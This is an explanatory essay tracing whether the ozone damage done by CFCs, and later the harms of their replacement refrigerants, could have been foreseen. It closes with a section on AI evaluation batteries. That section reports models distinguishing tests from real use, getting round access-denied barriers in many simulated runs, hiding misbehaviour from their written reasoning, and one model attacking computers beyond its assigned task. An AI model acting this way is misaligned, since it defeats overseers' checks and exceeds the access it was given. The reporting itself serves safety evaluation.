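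Losses on this scale would have been hard to detect at first. The calculated loss up to 1975 was at most about 2%, while the amount of ozone over the middle latitudes varies by about 25% between seasons. According to Solomon, the view in the early 1980s was that a decline of a few per cent might become observable in the twenty-first century.

The forecasts were modest because the cycle that Molina and Rowland described does most of its damage around 40 kilometres up, while most ozone lies between 10 and 30 kilometres. Even a heavy loss at 40 kilometres takes little from the total. Chlorine destroys more ozone at that height because free oxygen atoms are plentiful there and a smaller share of the chlorine is held in compounds that do not react with ozone. Later measurements confirmed this part of the theory rather well. By the 1990s about 10% of the ozone near 40 kilometres had gone, and the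 loss was greatest at about the height predicted.

However, Molina and Rowland acknowledged a gap in their calculations. They had considered only reactions between gases, and they wrote that "essentially nothing is known" about how chlorine might react with particles in the stratosphere. This warning did not describe any particular harm, so nobody reading it in 1974 would have known to look at the clouds over Antarctica.

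### The clouds over Antarctica

In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley was falling steeply every spring. The loss was far larger than anyone had forecast, and most of it was at altitudes of about 12 to 25 kilometres, well below where chlorine was expected to be most active.

At those heights, nearly all the chlorine from CFCs is normally held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), neither of which attacks ozone. Chlorine nitrate forms when chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide. Chemists call the two compounds reservoirs because they store chlorine that could become active again. As long as the chlorine stays in these reservoirs, ozone in the lower stratosphere is fairly safe.

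The Antarctic winter empties them. For months no sunlight reaches the stratosphere over the pole, and a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, keeps warmer air out. Below about −73 °C, thin clouds form from water and nitric acid, or from ice where it is colder still. These clouds are much older than CFCs: Robert Falcon Scott admired one in his diary in August 1911. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the two reservoirs react with each other:

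HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

This reaction hardly happens in clear air, but it is fast on a cloud particle. It turns two harmless compounds into chlorine gas (Cl₂), which escapes, and nitric acid (HNO₃), which stays in the cloud. The nitric acid holds nitrogen that would otherwise form nitrogen dioxide and bind the chlorine again. Some particles grow large enough to fall, taking their nitrogen out of that layer of air.

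Little else happens until the Sun comes back at the end of winter. Sunlight then splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which start to destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland's original cycle would be slow here, because it needs free oxygen atoms and there are few of them at this height. In 1987 Luisa Molina and Mario Molina described another cycle, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together:

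2Cl + 2O₃ → 2ClO + 2O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2Cl + O₂ (in two steps)

The cycle turns two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen and releases both chlorine atoms, which can then repeat it. Because the second step needs two molecules of chlorine monoxide, doubling its concentration makes that step four times as fast. Solomon attributes about 75% of the Antarctic ozone loss to this cycle and about 20% to a related one involving bromine.

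Scientists had other explanations to rule out. One was that the returning sunlight warmed the polar air and made it rise, bringing up ozone-poor air from below, but measurements of long-lived gases showed that the air was sinking. Another was that a burst of solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, but these were unusually scarce over Antarctica, as the cloud theory requires. The most direct evidence came from measurements of chlorine monoxide. In September, its concentration at around 20 kilometres was about one part per billion, roughly 100 times as much as reactions between gases alone could account for. At that concentration, nearly all the ozone at that height can disappear within 40 to 60 days.

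Antarctica loses about half of its total ozone column each September, and in the mid-1990s the loss over the South Pole reached about two thirds. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier forecasts of 5 to 7%, which were for the global average after many decades. The Antarctic loss covers one region for part of the year, and ozone-rich air flows back in when the vortex breaks up. Still, anyone who relied on the forecasts would have expected a small change, mostly in the next century, and no unusual loss at the poles. In the terms used earlier for tests, the calculations mismeasured the harm, because they estimated ozone loss but gave false reassurance about how large it would be and how soon it would happen. In the simulations of Guan and colleagues, the Antarctic loss is already detectable by 1976, two years after the theory was proposed.

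In 1978, before anyone knew about the Antarctic ozone loss, a researcher named Noxon reported that nitrogen dioxide drops sharply towards the poles, and nobody could explain why. Solomon thinks chemists might have predicted the loss if they had understood this "cliff" in the early 1980s, since the same cloud reactions cause both.

The same chemistry destroys ozone over the Arctic, but the loss is usually milder. Mountains and coastlines in the north set off large waves in the air that disturb and warm the vortex, so the clouds form less often. Weather also makes the Antarctic loss vary from year to year. The greatest shortfall of ozone in 2025 was 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the vortex was unusually large and strong, and the area of severe loss was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according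 to NOAA (2026). On 17 October the ozone over the South Pole would have made a layer just over one millimetre thick, compared with a global average of about three.

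## Could the harm have been foreseen before 1974?

In 1930, almost certainly nobody could have foreseen the harm. By about 1960, somebody could have shown that CFCs were building up in the air, and from the mid-1960s, a chemist who studied what happened to them in the stratosphere would have had a good chance of discovering the damage to ozone. People who say that nobody could have known may mean either that nobody asked where the gas went or that nobody could have answered. By the early 1970s, manufacturers were asking and had most of the facts they needed, but they still concluded that the gas did no harm.

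### What the argument needed

Molina and Rowland built their argument largely from results that other scientists had published for other reasons. Stolarski's *History of the study of atmospheric ozone* gives the dates of most of these results.

| What the argument needed | Who supplied it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone high in the air absorbs ultraviolet light | Hartley, then Fabry and Buisson | 1880–1913 |
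| Chlorine speeds up the breakdown of ozone | Weigert | 1907 |
| Sunlight both makes and destroys ozone | Chapman | 1930 |
| Air from near the ground rises into the stratosphere | Brewer and Dobson | 1949 |
| An instrument can detect a few parts per trillion of a CFC | Lovelock | Late 1950s |
| Traces of other gases can lower ozone through catalytic cycles | Hampson, Hunt, Crutzen | 1964–1970 |
| Human activity could add enough of such a gas to matter | Johnston | 1971 |
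| Chlorine has a catalytic cycle in the stratosphere | Stolarski and Cicerone | 1973 |
| Short-wave ultraviolet light splits CFCs | Laboratory chemists, including Sandorfy | By early 1974 |

In 1907 Weigert reported that chlorine gas greatly sped up the breakdown of ozone under blue light. The result came from work by chemists who wanted to know how pure ozone decays and found that impurities kept spoiling their measurements. In 1915 Weigert and a colleague, Böhm, noticed a similar effect with hydrogen under ultraviolet light, and in 1925 Griffith and McKeown mentioned in passing that bromine also speeds up the breakdown. These chemists were describing what happened in laboratory vessels and had no particular reason to think of the upper atmosphere.

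Sydney Chapman's 1930 theory explained ozone using only the chemistry of oxygen. It predicted that ozone should be most concentrated at a certain height in the stratosphere, and measurements from Switzerland supported this in 1934. It also wrongly predicted the most ozone over the equator, but in 1949 Brewer and Dobson attributed the error to a slow circulation that carries ozone towards the poles. With that correction, the theory worked well enough that chemists had little reason to look for other gases that destroy ozone. In 1950 Bates and Nicolet described the chemistry of hydrogen compounds in the upper atmosphere but did not connect it to catalytic ozone loss.

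In the mid-1960s, better chemical data showed that the theory's production and loss of ozone did not balance. Hampson suggested in 1964 that hydrogen compounds destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle. A year later Hunt put the reactions into a mathematical model, which lowered the calculated amount of ozone and brought it closer to measurements. Crutzen showed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides also destroy ozone. In 1971 Johnston calculated that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft could significantly increase those oxides and the loss of ozone. By the time he finished, Congress had ruled against the aircraft, according to Physics Today (1995).

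Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone began studying chlorine because the space shuttle's boosters would release hydrogen chloride in the stratosphere. In 1972 they talked to Don Stedman, who had studied chlorine reactions for his doctorate. He told them, "Chlorine destroys ozone. Everybody knows that!" Another colleague asked why they were bothering with the shuttle when it was a negligible source globally. Stolarski recalls answering that someone might one day find a larger source. CFCs were already a larger source. Refrigerators had been leaking them for decades, and spray cans were by then releasing far more.

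### Lovelock's measurements

James Lovelock was an English scientist who worked alone in a laboratory at home. In the late 1950s he invented the electron capture detector, which can find a few molecules of certain gases among a trillion molecules of air. Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* describes how he used it in 1970 to detect CFCs in air arriving in western Ireland from across the Atlantic. This surprised people, because rain or chemical reactions remove most pollutants within a short distance. In 1971 and 1972 he took the instrument on a research ship between Britain and Antarctica and found CFCs along the whole route, at up to 230 parts per trillion.

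Lovelock also met Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at Du Pont, the largest producer. Lovelock had estimated how many tonnes of CFC were in the world's air, and asked McCarthy how many had escaped since production began. The two figures were about the same, so almost none of the gas had broken down. The comparison required only a detector and the sales figures, not any knowledge of ozone. The detector had existed for more than ten years by then, though there would have been less gas to find in 1960.

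Lovelock published his measurements in *Nature* in 1973 and wrote that "the presence of these compounds constitutes no conceivable hazard". This was right about poisoning. Guinea pigs had breathed air with 20% Freon-12 for two hours without injury, and the highest concentration Lovelock found was almost a billion times lower. Prospect's *James Lovelock* connects the remark with his habit of asking how big a risk is before worrying about it. If that reading is right, he was judging the gas by its concentration in the air people breathe. He was interested in CFCs as tracers, because a gas that comes only from industrial countries and never changes shows where a mass of air has been.

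Lovelock later called the remark a "gratuitous blunder" in his autobiography, according to SourceWatch's *James Lovelock*. "Gratuitous" is fair, since a paper about where a gas is found does not need a verdict on its safety. But the gas was a good tracer because it was stable, and that stability was also the reason to ask what eventually happened to it.

### The manufacturers' inquiries

*Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons* (Bryce, 1971) is an internal memorandum, dated 13 September 1971, from 3M, an American company that made small quantities of other fluorine compounds. Bryce was responding to a claim by a Dr Libby that fluorocarbons have "no natural sink", meaning that nothing in nature removes them. Bryce thought this "obviously demands some attention".

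Bryce first estimated how fast the gas builds up. The world made about 2 billion pounds (0.9 million tonnes) of it a year. If all of that escaped and stayed in a layer of air one mile thick around the Earth, it would add one part in 3 billion each year, or one part per million in 3,000 years. This estimate was cautious. The true yearly rise was several times smaller, because the whole atmosphere would be about five miles thick at ground-level density.

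He then listed the ways in which the gas might leave the air:

- The sea could dissolve a little, perhaps 0.001 parts per million at most.
- Gamma radiation could break the molecules up, though probably too slowly to matter.
- Lightning had enough energy to do the same, and Bryce expected this to be "quite significant".
- Strong ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere would probably strip off the chlorine, after which ozone would attack what was left.

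In the last item, Bryce came remarkably close to foreseeing the harm. He had the right gas, light and altitude, and he included both chlorine and ozone. But he treated ozone as helping to dispose of the CFC, and he expected the chlorine to end up as hydrogen chloride, which rain would wash into the soil. He did not consider what the chlorine might do to the ozone before then.

Ozone makes up about 300 parts per billion of the whole atmosphere on average, according to Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*. Bryce's yearly addition of CFC, "only 1 part in approximately 3 x 10⁹", is about a thousandth of that. If each chlorine atom destroyed only one ozone molecule, the effect would be trivial even if all the gas broke down at once. But Rowland puts the real number at about 100,000 ozone molecules per atom, so the figure that seemed reassuring when Bryce left out the catalytic cycle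 is alarming once it is included. To his credit, Bryce concluded that nobody had determined how much any of the removal processes mattered.

The CFC industry was also paying for research. Ward, in *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report*, described the programme of 1970 to 1974 two years after it had been overtaken. He worked for Du Pont, which was then arguing against early restrictions, so he had a motive to make the industry look diligent. The programme was real work, however, by university scientists as well as Lovelock:

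| Question | Researchers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Are CFCs in the air far from where people release them? | Lovelock | Yes, and the amount is rising |
| Do they contribute to smog, or does smog destroy them? | Taylor and Pitts, California | Neither |
| Can ultraviolet light break them down? | Sandorfy, Montreal | Yes, but only light that does not reach the ground |

Ward acknowledges that these findings together implied that the gas would reach the stratosphere, where light would split it and free its chlorine. But he writes that early in 1974 the researchers expected the chlorine to turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans, so the impact on the environment "appeared negligible".

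The prediction of where the chlorine would end up was correct, but the programme failed to consider what the chlorine would do before it got there, which is when the damage happens.

By 1973, scientists connected with the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, a US government-funded study of supersonic aircraft, were speculating that chlorine might destroy ozone catalytically. The only sources of chlorine they had considered were rockets and volcanoes. Other researchers were studying CFCs, an enormous source of chlorine, to see whether they contributed to smog.

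### How Rowland and Molina got further

Rowland first learned of Lovelock's measurements at a workshop in Florida in January 1972. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland > Research Profile*, the US Atomic Energy Commission held such workshops to bring chemists and meteorologists together, and Rowland heard about them by chance from an official who shared his train compartment on the way to Vienna. In 1973 he asked the Commission, which had long funded his research on radioactive atoms, to let him study what happens to CFC-11 in the air. It agreed, provided he paid for the work from his existing budget.

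Molina joined Rowland later that year and chose the problem from several on offer. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry. By April 1974 Rowland was in Stockholm to lecture on the result, which they had reached in well under a year and without a large grant.

Rowland describes the work as repeatedly asking what happens next, first to the CFC, then to the chlorine atom it releases, and then to the chlorine monoxide that atom forms. The last step frees the chlorine again, and this finding showed that a scientific curiosity was a global problem. Bryce and the industry's scientists had asked what happens to the CFC but had assumed an answer for the chlorine.

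Even Rowland and Molina nearly stopped before they found the harm. Their first calculation suggested that CFCs would destroy a negligible amount of ozone, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science. They changed their minds when they worked out that the chlorine was regenerated after reacting with ozone and could destroy more.

### Could anyone have imagined it in 1930?

To foresee the harm, the General Motors chemists would have needed to know what destroys ozone, in the same year that Chapman published the first theory of how it forms. They would also have needed to know that air from the ground reaches the stratosphere, and how quickly, almost 20 years before Brewer and Dobson's work on the subject. Weigert's paper on chlorine was available, but it concerned chlorine gas, and the new refrigerant was attractive because its chlorine stayed bound in the molecule.

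The small quantities would also have misled them. If each of the roughly 8 million refrigerators sold with the gas in its first five years had held a kilogram, and all of them had leaked at once, they would have released 8,000 tonnes. That is less than 2% of the CFC-12 produced worldwide in 1972. Mixed through the whole atmosphere, it would come to about 0.4 parts per trillion, which would have been hard to detect even with Lovelock's instrument decades later. An engineer in 1935 could reasonably have concluded that the gas spread out until there was practically none of it anywhere.

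That reply became weaker every year after the Second World War, when manufacturers put CFCs in spray cans. The tests from the 1930s were still accurate, but CFC emissions were now much larger, so this was the natural time to ask again whether CFCs were safe.

Someone who did ask in the 1950s could have worked out much of the answer. Almost nothing near the ground removes the gas, so it must have been accumulating, and Lovelock's detector could soon have confirmed this. The circulation described in 1949 would carry some of it upwards. Almost any molecule breaks up if it absorbs ultraviolet light of a short enough wavelength, so chlorine would come off somewhere above most of the ozone. The remaining step was to remember or look up what chlorine does to ozone. Joe Farman, who led the team that later discovered the Antarctic ozone loss, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that society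 had been hurrying along so fast that it overlooked indications of a dead end around the corner.

### The trouble with hindsight

Farman wrote this after the outcome was known. Listing only the discoveries that the argument needed makes the argument look easy, because the list leaves out everything else chemists knew that turned out not to matter. A chemist in 1955 could not have known that the 1907 experiment with chlorine was important and thousands of others were not.

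People who asked where the gas goes before anyone knew the answer are a better guide to what foresight would have been like. Bryce listed four ways for the gas to leave the air and thought lightning the most promising, but it turned out to be unimportant. The industry's researchers tested for smog, a sensible choice for scientists in California. Lovelock had the best data in the world and saw the gas as a useful tracer. All of them were capable and knew far more than anyone had in 1955, yet they missed the harm, so asking where the gas goes was clearly not enough.

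But they all missed that the chlorine is used again and again. Other scientists were discussing this by 1972, and Bryce or Ward's colleagues might have learned it from a single conversation with Stedman. The excuse that the harm is clear only in hindsight is therefore weak for the early 1970s, because somebody already knew the missing fact and thought it was common knowledge. It is a much better excuse for the 1950s, when nobody was talking about catalytic cycles in the stratosphere, so there was no obvious person to ask.

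### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) classes CFC damage to the ozone layer as a case of ignorance until 1974. It distinguishes ignorance from risk and uncertainty. Under risk, people know what harm may occur and how likely it is, as with asbestos and lung disease since 1965. Under uncertainty, they know the possible harm but not its probability, as when farmers put antibiotics in animal feed and bacteria may become resistant. Under ignorance, they do not know what the harm would be, so they cannot give it a probability.

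The date suits a chronology of public warnings, and the agency acknowledges that "some may argue that important clues were missed earlier". (It also notes that its case authors, including Farman, mostly took part in the events they describe and have strong views.) But a single date implies that everyone was equally ignorant until that day. In 1973 Stolarski knew about chlorine and Du Pont knew about CFCs, but nobody knew about both.

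The European Environment Agency suggests paying attention to general properties, such as how long a chemical persists, when nobody can name a specific harm. General Motors could have applied this rule to CFC-12 in 1930, since it had chosen the gas partly for its stability. The rule would have identified CFC-12 as a substance to keep measuring, but not ozone as the thing at risk. It would also have treated carbon tetrafluoride as a greater concern, although that gas lasts even longer and does not harm ozone.

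From 1930 until about 1970, ozone loss was an unimagined harm of CFCs. For the first half of that period it was also close to unimaginable, but by the mid-1960s a determined chemist could have worked it out. In 1971, Johnston described how exhaust gases could thin the ozone layer. Checking whether another long-lived industrial gas might do the same then took no new idea, so from that point ozone loss was a harm the industry's programme left untested, even though nobody had yet blamed CFCs for it. It became an anticipated harm once Molina and Rowland published in June 1974, but forecasters mismeasured it, failing to predict the heavy loss over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985.

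## Did testing the replacements avoid the same mistake?

Testing the replacements only partly avoided the same mistake. After the discovery that CFCs destroy ozone, chemists began to score refrigerants for the damage they could do in the atmosphere, and this worked for ozone. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) harmed it much less than CFCs, and HFCs did not harm it. But HFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and the gas that has replaced them in most new cars breaks down into an acid that persists in water. Researchers had described both harms before the gases went into mass use.

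### Scoring a gas by the kilogram

The ozone depletion potential (ODP) of a gas is the ozone loss that a kilogram of it causes, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Researchers can calculate it with a computer model of the atmosphere. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, also give a shortcut for gases that contain chlorine:

ODP = (n/3) × (f/f₁₁) × (τ/τ₁₁) × (M₁₁/M)

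Here n is the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule, f is the share of its chlorine that the gas releases in the stratosphere, τ is its atmospheric lifetime and M is the mass of a molecule. The subscript marks the values for CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms.

HCFC-22 has one chlorine atom and a lifetime of 11.9 years, compared with 52 years for CFC-11. These figures and the molecular masses alone would give it an ODP of 0.12. The official value is 0.03, so its f must be about a quarter of CFC-11's. Much of the HCFC-22 that reaches the stratosphere comes down again with its chlorine still attached.

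The global warming potential (GWP) is the heat that a kilogram of a gas traps in the 100 years after its release, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. For most of these gases it is proportional to

a × τ × (1 − e^(−100/τ))

where a is the heat that a kilogram traps per year while it is in the air. Kilogram for kilogram, CFC-12 traps only about 15% more heat per year than HCFC-22, but it stays in the air nearly nine times as long. The formula makes its GWP about six times as high, which is close to the official ratio.

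| Gas | Atmospheric lifetime | ODP | GWP over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 0.73–0.81 | 10,300 |
| HCFC-22 | 11.9 years | 0.03 | 1,780 |
| HFC-134a | About 14 years | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFO-1234yf | 12 days | 0 | 0.5 |

*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) gives the values for CFC-12 and HCFC-22 from WMO's 2018 assessment. *Fluorocarbon Molecules environmental properties and main applications* (2024), an industry table from EFCTC, lists the values for HFO-1234yf from the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The GWP of HFC-134a is from the IPCC's 2007 report. Mixing editions matters little here, since the GWP of CFC-12 in the 2007 report was 10,900.

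Unlike the guinea pig tests, these scores cover what happens to a gas outdoors, and they can be calculated before anyone releases it. Burkholder and colleagues list 274 HCFCs and 162 HFCs. They used theoretical calculations where nobody had measured how a gas absorbs infrared light.

Like the guinea pig tests, though, the scores don't account for how much gas the industry makes. They also mostly cover the gas itself rather than the substances it turns into.

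### HCFCs and HFCs

Manufacturers began replacing CFCs with HCFCs after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances. HCFCs also deplete ozone, but their ozone depletion potentials are usually a tenth or less of those of CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to Willi and colleagues, so they reduced the damage while industry looked for something better. Governments anticipated the remaining ozone loss and accepted it for a time. Countries were still completing the HCFC phase-out in July 2026, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes.

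HFCs contain no chlorine, which solves the ozone problem. Their effect on the climate was predictable, because in 1975 the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs have many carbon-fluorine bonds, which absorb infrared light that would otherwise escape to space. According to Willi and colleagues, industry developed and tested HFC-134a in the 1970s but did not produce it commercially until after the Montreal Protocol. It was used in refrigerators and car air conditioners from the early 1990s.

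So people had foreseen the warming, and chemists had figures for it. But the treaty restricted gases for their effect on ozone, and HFC-134a had none. Switching to it from CFC-12 was also a clear improvement for the climate, because it causes about a seventh as much warming per kilogram. The warming became a problem because the world went on to use a great deal of HFC-134a.

Governments dealt with this in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the Montreal Protocol to limit the production and consumption of a list of HFCs. It counts each country's HFCs by multiplying the tonnage of each gas by its GWP, so it takes into account the quantity of each gas as well as its properties. The amendment came into force in January 2019. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The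 International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

### A gas that lasts 12 days

HFOs are HFCs with a double bond between two carbon atoms. Hydroxyl attacks this bond so readily that HFO-1234yf (CF₃CF=CH₂) lasts 12 days on average in the atmosphere. It has been in almost all new cars since 2017, according to the University of Bristol's *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe*.

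The carbon atom at one end of the molecule keeps its three fluorines after the attack, and the fragment containing it reacts with water in clouds to form trifluoroacetic acid, or TFA (CF₃COOH). Rain carries the TFA to the ground, and it accumulates in soil, crops and lakes. It is very hard to remove from water. The 12-day lifetime in the table applies only to the gas, and the fluorine stays in the environment for far longer.

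HFC-134a also forms TFA, but less of it. Hart, Hossaini and colleagues (2026), in *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid*, estimate that 9% of HFC-134a molecules become TFA. WMO (2022) reports that all HFO-1234yf molecules do. A molecule of HFO-1234yf weighs almost exactly the same as a molecule of TFA, so a kilogram of the gas becomes about a kilogram of acid. A kilogram of HFC-134a yields about 100 grams.

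Because of this tenfold difference, a fairly small amount of HFO-1234yf produces a lot of TFA. *TFA generation and deposition over Europe* (Holland, Adam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the world emits 22 times as much HFC-134a as HFO-1234yf, yet HFO-1234yf already produces 26–75% as much TFA as HFC-134a does. The simple yields above would give about 45%.

Hart and colleagues simulated the acid formed from HCFCs, HFCs and anaesthetic gases, but not HFOs. In their simulation, the amount reaching the ground rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 in 2022. The long-lived gases could explain almost all of the increase recorded in Arctic ice. Farther south, the model produced less acid than was measured. A short-lived gas like HFO-1234yf probably accounts for some of the difference there, since it breaks down before it can travel far.

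Atmospheric scientists had predicted this well over a decade before carmakers adopted HFO-1234yf. Hart and colleagues cite global models of TFA from HCFCs and HFCs published in 1995 and 1998. But few people followed up on the prediction. The first global inventory of HFO-1234yf emissions from passenger cars appeared in a 2026 preprint, *Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf*, when the gas had been in most new cars for almost a decade.

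### The dispute over the acid

In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction, in category 1B. It also recommended two labels for substances that persist and spread in water, according to Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification of forever chemical TFA* (2026). The evidence on reproduction came from animal studies, Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant* reports. The European Commission decides whether to act on the recommendations.

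A month later the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the amount of TFA it considers safe to consume from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The old limit, set in 2017, was based on limited data, according to EFSA's *Consumer health-based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*. The new one is based on a study in which rats given TFA had less thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. EFSA started from 8.6 milligrams per kilogram a day and divided by the usual safety factor of 100, then by about six to allow for gaps in the evidence on long-term toxicity, cancer and the developing immune system.

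Others think the acid matters little at present. WMO wrote in 2022 that TFA from refrigerants is "not expected to harm the environment over the next few decades", but acknowledged important gaps in knowledge. In 2024 the UN panel on the environmental effects of ozone depletion called the risk to people from TFA in surface water "de minimis" at current concentrations. EFCTC, which represents makers of these gases, quotes that assessment with approval. But PAN Europe's *EFSA’s new health-based values for TFA urge the ban of PFAS pesticides* quotes a toxicologist who considers even EFSA's new limit too lax.

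These positions conflict less than they seem to. A hazard class describes what a substance can do at some dose, while the UN panel was judging the doses people get today, which are small. EFSA's new limit allows a 70-kilogram adult about one milligram of TFA a day. If all the TFA in Hart and colleagues' simulation for 2022 were spread evenly through the world's rain and snow, two litres of that water would contain about a ten-thousandth of a milligram. Real exposure is higher, because TFA also comes from pesticides and collects in groundwater and food, but the margin is wide.

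The stronger argument for worrying is that TFA accumulates. If it becomes harmful at some future concentration, nobody will be able to remove it from the water. Nobody has described a way for traces of TFA to do outsized damage, as chlorine does through its catalytic cycle. But CFCs also looked harmless in 1973 because their concentrations were low, and nobody had yet published such a mechanism for them.

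TFA pollution was thus an anticipated harm by 1995, and nobody doubted that TFA persists. Toxicologists routinely check chemicals for effects on reproduction and hormones, so TFA's effects of this kind were largely untested harms, and regulators set a limit before they had enough data. If the committee is right about reproduction, the people who gave the reassurance in 2017 also mismeasured the danger.

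### The return of poisonous and flammable gases

Ruling out chlorine, strong greenhouse gases and TFA leaves few refrigerants that would also have satisfied General Motors in 1930. *Trifluoroacetic acid TFA assessment for classification in new hazard classes submitted*, from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), lists market-ready alternatives, including ammonia, carbon dioxide and hydrocarbons. Ammonia is poisonous, and propane, a hydrocarbon, is highly flammable. Even HFO-1234yf is mildly flammable, because the double bond that exposes it to hydroxyl also makes it easier to burn.

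Engineers now accept some of these dangers and design the machine to control them. Suppose a refrigerator leaks 150 grams of propane into the sealed 30-cubic-metre kitchen of the earlier example. The gas would make up less than 0.3% of the air. If it all stayed in the bottom seventh of the room, it would reach 1.9% there, just under the 2% or so that propane needs to burn. It would still be more concentrated near the leak, so the designer also has to keep sparks away from the pipes. The size of the charge matters so much because a kilogram of propane would bring the whole room near that 2%.

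This does relax the original two criteria, but a test in a room can measure the remaining danger. The industry accepts this danger to avoid harms that are slower and harder to reverse, but the European Partnership for Energy and the Environment, a trade association, prefers to keep fluorinated refrigerants under existing EU rules and reduce leaks, according to Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026).

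### Screening for persistence

Each new score dealt with a harm that somebody had named. Regulators can instead screen substances for general properties such as persistence, as the European Environment Agency suggested. The European Union does this with the two labels proposed for TFA, which CIRS Group's *ECHA Risk Assessment Committee classifies trifluoroacetic acid TFA and its salts* (2026) describes as relatively new. One covers substances that are persistent, mobile and toxic. The other covers substances that are very persistent and very mobile, and requires no evidence of toxicity. A substance is very persistent if, for example, half of it takes more than 60 days to break down in water. It is very mobile if it binds so weakly to soil that water easily carries it away.

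CFC-12 might have met the persistence threshold, since it hardly breaks down in water. But these labels were designed to protect drinking water, and a regulator who acted on them would have checked wells and rivers while the gas accumulated in the air. A limit on atmospheric lifetime would have worked better. A one-year limit, for example, would flag CFC-12, HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, but not HFO-1234yf unless the rule also covered breakdown products.

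Research on planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay stable, uses broader criteria. A chemical is a threat if it meets three conditions: it disrupts a vital planetary process, nobody notices until the effect is global, and the effect is hard to reverse. CFC-12 met all three. Nobody could have checked the first in 1930, but a long-lived gas that spreads everywhere might meet the other two. Hart and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal to treat TFA as a threat of this kind.

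A screen like this would flag a very large number of substances. More than five million known compounds contain the group of atoms that can end up as TFA, by one estimate that Hart and colleagues cite, though most will never reach the air in quantity. A limit on atmospheric lifetime alone would also flag nitrogen and argon, which make up most of the air. Combining persistence with the amount released by industry would remove many such cases, and would have pointed increasingly strongly to CFC-12 after the Second World War.

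Nobody has a reliable count of the harmless substances that would remain. A reliable count would require showing that each one does no harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of. For example, carbon tetrafluoride is a powerful greenhouse gas that stays in the air for tens of thousands of years, but it would look like a false alarm to someone concerned only with ozone.

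## Which harms do AI evaluation batteries cover?

AI evaluation batteries mostly cover harms that people have already described, from bad medical advice to help with making biological weapons. Few tests are designed to find other harms, and AI companies' written safety policies hardly commit the companies to looking for them. The results can also be misleading about the harms that the tests do cover, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

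### What OpenAI tests before a release

When developers release a major AI model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the results. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published one in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in these areas:

| Area | Harms that the tests look for |
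|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Helping with violence, self-harm, hateful content or fraud |
| Users under 18 | Unsuitable replies about eating disorders, self-harm, sex, gore, emotional reliance, or age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges |
| Attacks on the model | Jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in a web page or document that misdirect the model |
| Health | Poor medical advice, and poor responses to people in mental distress |
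| Accuracy | False statements presented as fact |
| Unauthorised actions | Getting round restrictions, making purchases, leaking or deleting data |
| Deception | Claiming to have done work that the model has not done |
| Resistance to monitoring | Misbehaviour that does not show in the model's written reasoning |
| Catastrophic capabilities | Helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, speeding up AI research |

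OpenAI's later system cards are similar. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, has many of the same headings and a separate benchmark for mental health. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, again singles out biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement for the most serious ratings. Other developers choose their own tests, so their lists may differ.

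OpenAI tests whether a model respects warnings by putting it in a simulated workplace just after it has run into a barrier, such as an access-denied message. The model fails if it looks for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards that might have stopped the model.

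Many of the tests are based on problems that had already occurred. OpenAI built its tests of harmful requests around cases that existing models had not handled well, and its accuracy tests around conversations in which users had flagged an error. After a model attacked computers outside its assigned task in an internal exercise, OpenAI wrote a test for that behavior.

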